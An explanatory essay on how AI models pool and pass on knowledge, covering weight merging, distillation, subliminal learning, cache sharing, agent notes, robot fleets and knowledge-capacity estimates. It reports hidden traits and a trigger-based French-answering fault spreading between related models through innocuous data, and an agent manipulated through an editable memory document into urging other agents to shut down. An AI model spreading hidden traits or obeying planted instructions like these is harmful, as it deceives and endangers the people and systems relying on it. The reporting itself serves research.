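A toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another shows why. Model A has the weights 1 and 4, and model B has 4 and 1, so both multiply by 4, but their average has the weights 2.5 and 2.5 and multiplies by 6.25. Suppose instead that both models start with the weights 2 and 2, and that training takes A to 2.1 and 2, and B to 2 and 2.1. Their average then has the weights 2.05 and 2.05 and multiplies by 4.2025, which is close to the 4.2 of each model.

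Many different arrangements of a network's weights do the same job. Two networks that start from different random numbers usually end up with different arrangements, and averaging their weights gives a poor network unless someone first matches the corresponding parts. Versions of one base model usually stay close enough in their weights to be averaged. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) showed that averaging the weights of several versions of an image model often gave a more accurate model than the best single version.

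Those versions had all trained for the same task. Training on different tasks may move the same weight in opposite directions, and averaging the changes then spoils both skills. TIES-Merging, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, drops the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. This protects the stronger change but discards the opposing one.

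The evidence on whether such methods help copies that synchronise often is mixed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team got better results from averaging than from TIES-Merging or another method, Iso-C. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports an improvement from a method based on Iso-C. The gain was largest with 128 copies, while the Google team tested at most 16, so the two findings may be compatible. The Google team also suggests that merging methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different kinds of data. A thousand agents learning at a thousand workplaces would be in that position, and merging what they learned would constantly require choosing between opposing changes.

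### What a copy learns at work

The copies described so far were in training. Hinton's comparison to 10,000 people suggests that copies also learn while they do their jobs, and that the rest instantly know what each one has learned. An article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews (March 2026) objects to his word "instantly", because today's language models do not learn in real time and do nearly all of their learning before a version is released. Chatbots seem to learn from their users because they save parts of earlier conversations and add them to the next one, but their weights do not change.

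Most chatbots don't learn from each conversation as it happens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that providers update deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months. If a copy works out on Monday why a customer's software keeps crashing, the other copies won't have the answer on Tuesday unless somebody has written it down. The next version may have it if the provider keeps the conversation and trains on it. That is much slower than "instantly", but a few weeks is still quick compared with the time a discovery takes to reach every doctor in the world.

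Some of the article's other objections are weaker. It correctly says that copies on different machines don't compute exactly the same thing, because rounding and the order of operations vary, but DiLoCo deliberately lets copies drift apart for dozens of steps and still gets a good model. The article also asks what happens if training on one server's data would lower a weight and training on another's would raise it. Such conflicts occur at every step of ordinary training, and averaging resolves them. The network can often fit both sets of data by changing other weights so that it behaves differently in different contexts. The harder problem, which the article also notes, is deciding which conversations to learn from, since users make jokes and mistakes and some try to mislead the model. The article concludes that real-time learning across the whole world is close to impossible in principle,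 but it bases this partly on a chatbot's answer, which is weak evidence.

In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that copy their best AI workers, along with everything those workers have learned on the job, and merge what the copies learn. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, from later the same year, he says that models can't yet learn on the job. A new employee is useful after six months because she has come to understand the business and learned from small failures, while a model can only be given better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He still expects that once models can learn on the job, pooling what their copies learn will make them improve very quickly.

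Notes help a little. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that kept their weights fixed and stored what they learned in a file. On 97 tasks, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without notes, 10.3 per cent with notes from experience, and 17.0 per cent with notes from instruction. But its chance of doing the same task correctly four times in a row was 3.1 per cent in all three cases. Patel's saxophone students might likewise play well occasionally but not reliably.

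Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts when it read notes from a different model, Sonnet, a higher rate than with its own notes. The two models therefore did not have to be copies for the notes to help. While at work, most machines share what they learn in writing, as people do, and any advantage they have over people comes from reading faster.

Recommendation and advertising systems are exceptions, having updated themselves from people's clicks for over a decade. Another is the autocomplete model in Cursor, a code editor. Its developer reported in 2025 that it trained the model on which suggestions users accepted and released new versions during the day. Autocomplete suits this kind of training because millions of users show within seconds whether they like a suggestion, whereas a lawyer who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not find out for a year.

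### Forgetting

Updating the weights more often would also risk making the model forget what it knew. Networks are bad at continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from new experience while it is in use, without losing earlier knowledge. When a network trains only on new data, it can rapidly get worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many things, so changes that help with insurance claims may damage the model's French. In ordinary training, engineers shuffle the data, so French text keeps appearing and corrects the damage. This correction is missing when a model trains for a month only on insurance claims.

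*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the dilemma as one between plasticity, a network's readiness to change, and stability. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for learning from feedback during use, cites evidence that language models forget more as they get bigger. It also lists the usual remedies. A developer can store examples from earlier tasks and mix them into new training data, have the model generate such examples, or train only a small add-on to the weights.

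A common way to limit forgetting is to add new parts to the model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that freeze the original weights and add new ones for each task, which later tasks cannot overwrite. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) leave all the weights unchanged and learn small corrections to the signals inside the network. Similar tasks share a correction, and a penalty limits how much each new task changes it. Every task also gets a small private correction in the deepest layers. Hossen and colleagues report less forgetting than with strong methods that train add-ons, on several benchmarks and model sizes.

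When an agent stores what it learns in a private add-on, other agents' lessons can't interfere with it, but those agents can't use it either. Shared weights make each lesson available to every agent but leave it open to interference. Hossen and colleagues compromise by sharing some parts among similar tasks and keeping others private. They judge which tasks are similar by how each one changes the model's outputs.

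Pooling might also reduce forgetting somewhat. A thousand agents in different jobs have more varied experience than any one of them, so a model trained on all of it would be less likely to specialize in one job. It could still lose old knowledge that none of the agents had needed recently. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) treats an agent's stored notes as a form of continual learning alongside changes to its weights. For now, notes are the safer choice, because adding one does not damage the model's existing skills.

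### Robots that share experience

Robots have come closest to what Hinton describes. In an experiment Google researchers reported in 2016, between 6 and 14 robot arms practised picking objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months, and one network, trained on all the attempts, learned to predict which movements would end in a successful grasp. A single arm would have needed many months to make as many.

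More recent fleets send updated weights back to the robots while they work. *SOP* (2026) connected ten two-armed robots to a central computer. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and restocked shelves, and people corrected them when they were about to fail. The computer trained one model on experience from all the robots, mixed with older demonstrations, and the robots fetched new weights in seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, the model succeeded in at least 94 per cent of attempts at each kind of task.

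For shelf restocking, the researchers varied the fleet size and measured how long it took to reach an 80 per cent success rate.

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% | Total robot-minutes | Success after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one and together used 65 per cent more robot time, so the paper's description of this as nearly linear is generous. The robots probably learned some of the same things. But they ended up with a better model, and the paper suggests that a robot learning alone adapts too closely to the quirks of its own workstation.

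The kind of data mattered more than the amount. One model began with a success rate of about 57 per cent. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised it to 61 per cent, while three hours of the robots' own practice, with corrections, raised it to 80 per cent. The demonstrations showed people doing the task well, while the practice dealt with this particular model's mistakes.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extended this to up to 96 robots, without corrections. People only reset the scene after each attempt and marked it as a success or a failure. The model learned by imitating the successful attempts. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of what the robot had seen and done shortly before the failure, searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trained the model more heavily on those.

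The largest fleet learned to pack a phone, its charger and three other items into a box and close it. The model's success rate rose from 79.2 per cent to 98.3 per cent with 96 robots. The researchers measured this over 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75 per cent of the time, though people would presumably do better packing with their own hands.

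Pooling did not always help. With only eight robots, the model got worse at both packing phones and assembling stools. The researchers suspect that small fleets had too few successes to match the variety of the failures. With 16 robots, the model reached 86.7 per cent on phone packing, but only 64.2 per cent, well below its starting point, when they turned off the search and trained on all the successes equally. Both runs pooled the successes of all 16 robots, so the difference came from choosing which ones to learn from.

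In the comparison between fleet sizes, every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more practice in total. The results therefore don't show whether 96 robots learn more in a day than one robot would in 96 days. The distinction may not matter to a company that needs trained robots soon. It matters more for the argument from sharing, because if the amount of practice explains the gain, one robot could learn just as much given enough time.

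The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in about seven hours of work, and the data from one typical attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes. If the others were similar, the total was 15.5 terabytes, or about 124 trillion bits. From this the robots learned to pack a phone more reliably, a job a person could probably learn in a few minutes from a colleague's demonstration.

Forgetting is also still a problem for robots. The 96-robot system trained a separate model for each task. *SOP* used one model for all its tasks, but leaves open how a fleet could keep learning new skills without losing old ones. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) also calls it an open problem to learn from a fleet's experience while keeping a model's general abilities. Each fleet in these two experiments had only one type of robot. The 96-robot model outputs joint movements for two particular arms, so a robot with a different body could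 not pack phones just by loading the weights.

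## How does knowledge pass between machines that are not copies of each other?

Averaging weights works for copies and closely related models, but not for models of different makes. Often the weights can't even be paired up. For example, a model with 410 million weights has 250 million with no counterpart in a model with 160 million.

Even models of the same size can store the same fact in different places. One may store information about the sticking valve mostly in its fifth layer and another mostly in its eleventh, so averaging their weights would mix the valve weights of one with unrelated weights of the other. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that networks have to start out very similar to end up with similar internal structures, unless the data push them towards one particular structure.

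Models of different makes can share only what they produce while running: their outputs, their internal states and the notes they write.

### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, one model, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method in 2015. The student can have any size and layout, since no weights change hands. At every point in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the student changes its own weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. A common loss for one point in the text is

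Σ p_T(v) × [ln p_T(v) − ln p_S(v)]

where p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p_S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree completely.

Suppose the text so far is "The valve on the old pump sticks in", and only three words can come next.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the full distribution | Push from the word "winter" alone |
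|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| January | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| summer | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

The loss is 0.236 + 0.229 − 0.104 = 0.361. To reduce it, training moves the student's score for each word up or down by the target probability minus the student's own. Training on the teacher's full distribution raises the score for "January", which the student had given too low a probability. If the student is given only the word that the teacher happened to pick, the target is 1 for "winter" and 0 for everything else, so training lowers the score for "January" instead. Over thousands of samples, "January" would come up a quarter of the time and the changes would average out to those from the full distribution, but the full distribution gives the student the same information at once.

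Two models' distributions can be compared only over the same tokens. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distilled between families of small models and counted only the tokens that were the same in both vocabularies. Models can exchange plain text without shared tokens, because each can split up the words in its own way.

Distillation is much slower than loading weights, since every student needs its own training run, and a smaller student usually performs worse than its teacher. The student also learns only about situations that come up in the training text. One remedy is to have the student write the text and the teacher give its own probabilities for each token, so that training corrects the student's own mistakes. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for an animal. Training on a few hundred different texts, each used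 several times, had about 90 per cent of the effect of training on 20,000.

### What unrelated data can carry

A model's outputs can also carry traits that no reader would find in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that this worked when both models came from the same base model, the trained network from which developers make later versions. It did not work, for example, when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model was trained on them.

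The usual explanation is that a teacher's preference for owls slightly shifts the numbers it writes, in a way that depends on its weights. When a student with nearly the same weights learns to write those numbers, the changes to its weights also move it towards preferring owls. A student with different weights would have to change in different ways to learn the same numbers.

Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything about spelling or counting letters and trained a student from the same base model on the remaining answers. In the best version of the experiment, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for its teacher. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.8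 per cent before training and 9.5 per cent after. It reached 80.9 per cent when they trained it on counting directly, so it could learn the task, but it did not learn it from the Qwen model's answers.

In these experiments, students learned much more from a teacher's full probability distributions than from its chosen outputs alone. One teacher had learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, and it then continued lists of ordinary words. The predictions of a student that matched its probabilities for those words accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the function's outputs, while those of a student that saw only the chosen words accounted for none. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that matched its probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts.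 A student that saw only the numbers never got above 17 per cent, even with 4.5 million lists.

Later work found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, though transfer is much weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. Tang and colleagues ran the comparison many times. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their data in a different order, only 19 per cent did, and their median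 gain was 0.8 points.

When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's full probability distributions, they found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But a full distribution includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear", so the student can learn the preference directly from that. When they left animal names out of the loss, some of the effect remained between copies of one model, but almost none remained when a model with 160 million weights taught one with 410 million.

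Something learned by one model can carry over to a closely related model even if the two are not identical. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of the model OLMo 3. The internal pattern behind a preference in one version helped predict the numbers that the other version wrote, though less well than the other version's own pattern did. Patterns from a different model family did not help.

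Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it largely disappeared when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing, and it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, so the paper's title overstates the case, but the effect is easy to lose.

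Unrelated models mostly pass on what their outputs openly express. Related models can pass on more, including things that nobody chose to share, so a network of them could spread a hidden fault like the French rule as well as a skill.

### Handing over internal states

As a language model reads text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token and stores them in a cache so the model doesn't have to process the text again. The cache holds the model's interpretation of the text, such as whether "bank" means a river bank. A model could send this cache to another model instead of describing its interpretation in words.

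Copies of a model can pass knowledge to each other without translating it. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had agents solve problems in a chain, as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent worked through up to 80 steps without producing words, by feeding the output of its last layer back in as its next input. It then passed its whole cache to the next agent, which could continue as if it had done the earlier work itself. Only the last agent wrote anything.

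Across nine benchmarks, the system was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than single agents or agents that wrote to each other. But accuracy was slightly lower on one set of easy science questions, where a Qwen model with 8 billion weights scored 98.8 per cent with caches and 99.1 per cent with text. The system produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens than the agents that wrote to each other and finished about four times as fast. Zou and colleagues calculate that wordless steps could be 471 times as efficient as text for their largest model, but the measured gain in speed was much smaller.

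Newer systems of this kind also rely on copies. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), all four agents run the same model. *SkillMem* (2026) uses Zou's design and adds an external store of skills.

Different models need a way to convert one model's cache into a form the other can use. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found that the caches of two Qwen models of different sizes differed so much that they occupied separate regions when plotted. They trained a small network to convert one model's cache and add it to the other's, leaving both models unchanged. The tokens and layers must also correspond, so their system splits the text into tokens again for the model that shares its cache, and pairs up the layers starting from the last. A learned switch at each layer controls whether the converted cache is added.

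They tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent higher than with a single model. Compared with models that communicated in text, accuracy was about 3 to 5 per cent higher and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average.

Passing the cache saved time mainly because the sending model didn't have to write a message. With one pair of very small models, a question took 1,596 milliseconds when one wrote to the other, including 1,312 to write an 80-token message. Passing the cache took 445 milliseconds in total. Machines, like people, read much faster than they write. The receiver could read 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds, or about 10,000 a second, while the other model wrote only 61 a second. Even at that speed, assuming four characters a token and Shannon's one bit per character, it wrote about 244 bits a second, or 19 times the rate of human speech by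 the same method.

The translation is imperfect. Converted caches covered only part of the range of the receiver's own caches, which Fu and colleagues take to mean that models interpret the same text differently. The translator also has to learn from examples, and the main experiments used 500,000. If every pair of models needs a translator in each direction, ten models need 90, and a new version of any model may need new translators.

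A more serious limit for the argument about accumulating knowledge is that this exchange doesn't last. Both models in the experiment read the same question, and one received the other's interpretation of it. The receiver's weights stayed the same, so it needs the other model's help again for the next question. People also can't read a cache, so it's hard to check what one machine has passed to another.

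### Notes and skill files

Machines that need to keep what they learn, or pass it to a different kind of model, mostly write it down. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. The program stores an agent's memory in ordinary text files and puts the agent's instructions into the model's input at every turn. The agent keeps one file of long-term memories and a log for each day, and a search tool finds old notes by meaning rather than exact wording. Before the program shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important.

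The reader of such a file needs to understand the language it is written in, but doesn't need the writer's weights, vocabulary or layout. It gets only what the writer included.

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents with and without such files. Files written by people raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, but files that agents wrote for themselves before starting a task gave no benefit on average. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large did better with notes from a different model, Sonnet, than with its own. These results would fit together if a note helps only when its author knew something the reader didn't, because an agent that writes its own instructions before trying a task has not learned anything new.

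Instructions can fail even between two copies if their surroundings differ. Shapira and colleagues ran two agents, Doug and Mira, on separate virtual machines with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Doug had learned to download research papers with help from people, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira.

Doug first suggested a command that worked on its own machine. On Mira's, the command fetched only a 1.9-kilobyte file, because the website had returned a test meant to keep out bots instead of the paper. Mira's machine also had no browser. Doug then suggested trying another address on the same site or asking a person to send the file, and explained how to install the browser setup it used itself. The other address worked. This is a single case, and people started the exchange, but it shows why copying a procedure may not be enough. Doug's method depended partly on facts about its own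 machine, and neither agent knew those facts were relevant until the command failed on Mira's.

Agents can pass on bad instructions just as easily. Ash, another agent in the study, ran a different model, Kimi K2.5. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. When reminded of one, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Doug and Mira did better in a second exchange, when one of them recognised a researcher's request to the other as attempted manipulation and the two agreed on a safety policy.

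### A store of knowledge outside any model

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful version of shared notes. It argues that what an agent learns currently gets stuck in one of three places: its weights, which can't be read or moved to a different model; the text of a conversation, which disappears when the session ends; or a memory store, which usually belongs to one system. Since companies replace agents within months, much of the learning has to be repeated.

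Their solution is a shared store of explicit knowledge that many agents can add to and that outlasts all of them. Each entry would contain a statement, when it holds, where it came from and how well tested it is. In one of their examples, an agent whose online checkout times out after payment should look at the order history before trying again. The raw log of the failed purchase would count only as evidence. An entry should also separate facts about the website from advice that depended on the old agent's model, since a new model may not need it.

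Storing the entries would be easier than maintaining them. Software would have to merge differently worded entries with the same meaning, find general rules in particular cases and correct mistakes. Gao and colleagues set rules for this work. Ten copies of one report must not count as ten confirmations, and if somebody withdraws a source, the system must flag every conclusion that depends on it. In the painkiller example, once someone corrected the pharmacist's mistaken belief, such rules would have helped the system find every agent's conclusion that depended on it.

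Gao and colleagues propose this as a research programme and have not tested such a store. They concede that a strong model with access to the raw records might answer a given question just as well. In their view, a store would still be useful because agents could reuse the work, people could check it, and it would survive a change of model. They also acknowledge that Cyc, an earlier attempt to write down knowledge by hand, cost a great deal and remained incomplete. Automatic collection makes entries cheaper, but software still has to determine which ones are true and when they apply.

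The proposal starts from the observation that people share knowledge by writing down laws, recipes and theorems, not by passing their brains to each other. It would give machines something like a scientific literature. A model could read the entries, or a developer could train the knowledge into its weights, but training is unreliable when an entry contradicts what the model has already learned. Gao and colleagues cite a test of one method for converting documents into weights, in which accuracy fell from 68 to 16 per cent as the model's prior belief in the contradicted fact got stronger.

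### How far have they escaped language?

Machines of different makes can communicate without language while answering a single question, if somebody has trained a translator between them. To pass on lasting knowledge, they still partly depend on language. A student model that trains on the teacher's full probability distributions learns more than the teacher's words convey, but it has to train for a long time. Otherwise the machines depend on text, as people do, though they write and read it much faster, and any number of them can read the same note at once.

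The machines' owners also have reasons not to share. The experiments with caches and full distributions mostly used models whose weights are public, because the researchers had to run both models and read numbers from inside them. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has little reason to give a competitor that access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Full distributions would make such copying easier, which gives owners a reason to release only text.

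Businesses that use agents have their own secrets. A factory whose agent has found a cheaper way to run a process gains by keeping it from other factories, even if all of them rent the same model. A law firm may have no right to share what its agent learned from a client's files.

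## How much of what people know do machines already hold?

Hinton has claimed several times that chatbots already know far more than any one person. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more", according to Fortune (2023), while MIT Sloan reported that he said a thousand times as much. At Georgetown University in November 2025, he said thousands of times as much, according to La Razón's *Geoffrey Hinton, padrino de la IA, asusta sobre el poder*. He explained that a model has about 1 per cent as many connections as a human brain but vastly more experience, because it learns from trillions of words and people have only one lifetime to learn in.

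### Thousands of times more than one person?

Language models train on far more words than a person hears or reads. The Educating Silicon blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that a person hears about 5 million words a year and might read another 5 million by finishing a book a week. That adds up to between 100 and 200 million words by the age of 20. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 11 trillion words, roughly 73,000 times the midpoint of that range.

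This ratio is a poor measure of knowledge, though, because much of the text is repeated. Removing all the duplicates from FineWeb, a public collection of web text about as big as Llama 3's training set, shrinks it by roughly three quarters. Models also need far more repetition than people do. A new worker who hears once that the valve on the old pump sticks in winter may remember it for years, but a model may need to see a fact hundreds of times before it reliably retains it. And the 20-year-old has also spent two decades seeing, touching and moving, which a word count leaves out.

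A fairer comparison is between what people and models retain. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on how quickly people take in and forget text, pictures and other material to estimate that a person accumulates about a billion bits over a lifetime. By the measurements described below, a model with a trillion weights can hold between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits, or 2,000 to 3,600 times as much.

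So Hinton's "thousands" is about right if Landauer was right and the model's weights are full of facts, but both assumptions are doubtful. Zheng and Meister estimated that a person could absorb at most just under 4 gigabytes, or about 32 billion bits, in 100 years. The model would hold only 60 to 115 times that much. Neither estimate includes much physical skill, such as a surgeon's. Even the lower ratio supports Hinton's main point about facts that people have written down, though his multiple is a guess.

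### Expert questions

Tests give a more direct comparison. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who have doctorates or are studying for them. Experts in the relevant field got about 65 per cent right on the larger set it comes from. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from about a thousand contributors, on subjects from classics to rocket engineering. Its organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores, below 10 per cent in early 2025, were low by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 per cent without any tools, and newer models have probably scored higher. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and the full exam among its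 old tests. It instead uses a selection from the exam called HLE-Diamond.

The answer key also has mistakes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts about 29 per cent of the answers, so a model that knew those subjects perfectly would lose marks.

No one person could do well across the whole exam, since hardly any classicist can also answer questions about rocket engines. But people wrote all the questions and know the answers, or believe they do. A model with a perfect score would have matched a thousand specialists on the questions they chose to ask. That is far more than any individual could do, but it is still within what humanity knows.

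### Obscure facts and confident mistakes

Both exams mix knowledge with reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests recall more directly, with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software, and it lets a model decline to answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero.

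When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong nearly as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, which is now in version 1.1. Newer models were also out by then, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi compares in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

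These scores imply how often the models were confidently wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68 per cent, so its score of 46 means it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and declined or was only partly right on about 10 per cent. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to about two in three. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, at most 66 per cent, but gave wrong answers to no more than 12 per cent. Which model knows more depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

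*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers more obscure facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a small museum or the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question that the third model could answer but the second couldn't went into the third tier, and questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh.

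GPT-5.5 Pro did best, with 83.4 per cent overall and 72.2 per cent on the sixth tier. On the seventh, the leading models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Li also had GPT-5 write some of the questions, but it was bad at identifying what models don't know. About 82 per cent of its questions ended up in the two easiest tiers, however obscure they were meant to be, so most of the harder ones had to come from databases.

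The results depended heavily on model size. Among models with published sizes, those with ten times as many weights scored about 16 percentage points higher. Over almost three years of releases, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models got much better at reasoning in that time. This makes sense, because a better method can help a small model do algebra, but the model still has to store facts such as the year a museum opened.

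Two features of the test weaken this result a little. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one missed them. This removes ambiguous questions but also makes the link with model size look tidier than it is. The test also counts "I don't know" as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 per cent, well below the earlier Opus 4.6 at 73.5 per cent, probably because it declined to answer more often.

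Models still make mistakes on things that almost anybody can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single questions right, but they got all four questions in a related group right only 85.8 per cent of the time on average. Most of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all four right 88.5 per cent of the time. Across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People get this kind of knowledge by seeing things for themselves, whereas models get it from other people's photographs.

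### How many facts fit in the weights?

To measure how much a model can store, researchers train it on data whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; a different Li) generated short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random from fixed lists, so no model could guess them.

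With 200 possible cities, a birthplace contains log₂ 200, or 7.6, bits of information. The birth date contains 16.0 bits, the university 8.2, the subject 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the pronoun 1. The place of work adds nothing because it is always the employer's headquarters. The total is about 48 bits for each person, plus a few for the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models of many sizes on different numbers of biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. With enough training, models of every size levelled off at about 2 bits per weight. A model with 100 million weights could therefore store roughly 4 million of these biographies. It could also answer questions such as when a given person was born, so it had not just memorized the sentences.

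"Enough training" meant training on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wordings. With 100 repetitions, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When worthless text made up seven eighths of the training data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without that text. Putting a marker before the useful text, as one might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article, meant that only about half the useful knowledge was lost.

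In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. A string that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to write down, so they measured memorisation by how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training data. Capacity came to about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

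The constant depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test in which small models memorised random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. The models Morris and colleagues used were also tiny by current standards. The largest whose capacity they list individually has 6.9 million weights, so applying their figure to a trillion weights assumes it holds for models 145,000 times as big.

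On that assumption, a trillion weights hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. At the rate of Morris and colleagues, they hold 450 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. The best current models may have more than a trillion weights. Li estimates from its test score that GPT-5.5 Pro has about 5.3 trillion, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 17 trillion.

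### How big is the written record?

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At four bytes a token, that is 1.2 million gigabytes, about 2,700 to 4,800 times what a trillion weights can hold. A model that size could apparently retain only a small fraction of the text.

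But a petabyte of text contains far less than a petabyte of knowledge. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes repeated training on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues say raised it by a factor of two to five, so there are perhaps 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. English takes up eight bits per character on a disk but, by Shannon's estimate, carries only about one bit of information per character. The web also contains duplicate text, and if removing duplicates shrank the whole stock as much as it shrinks FineWeb, three quarters of it would go.

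Most of what remains is still wording. Two articles may describe the same treaty in different sentences, and a student who has understood one learns few new facts from the other. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits a word. The table applies these corrections one after another.

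| Public text | Size | Multiple of what a trillion weights hold |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated, 300 trillion tokens | 1,200 terabytes | 2,700–4,800 |
| Without repeat passes, 100 trillion tokens | 400 terabytes | 900–1,600 |
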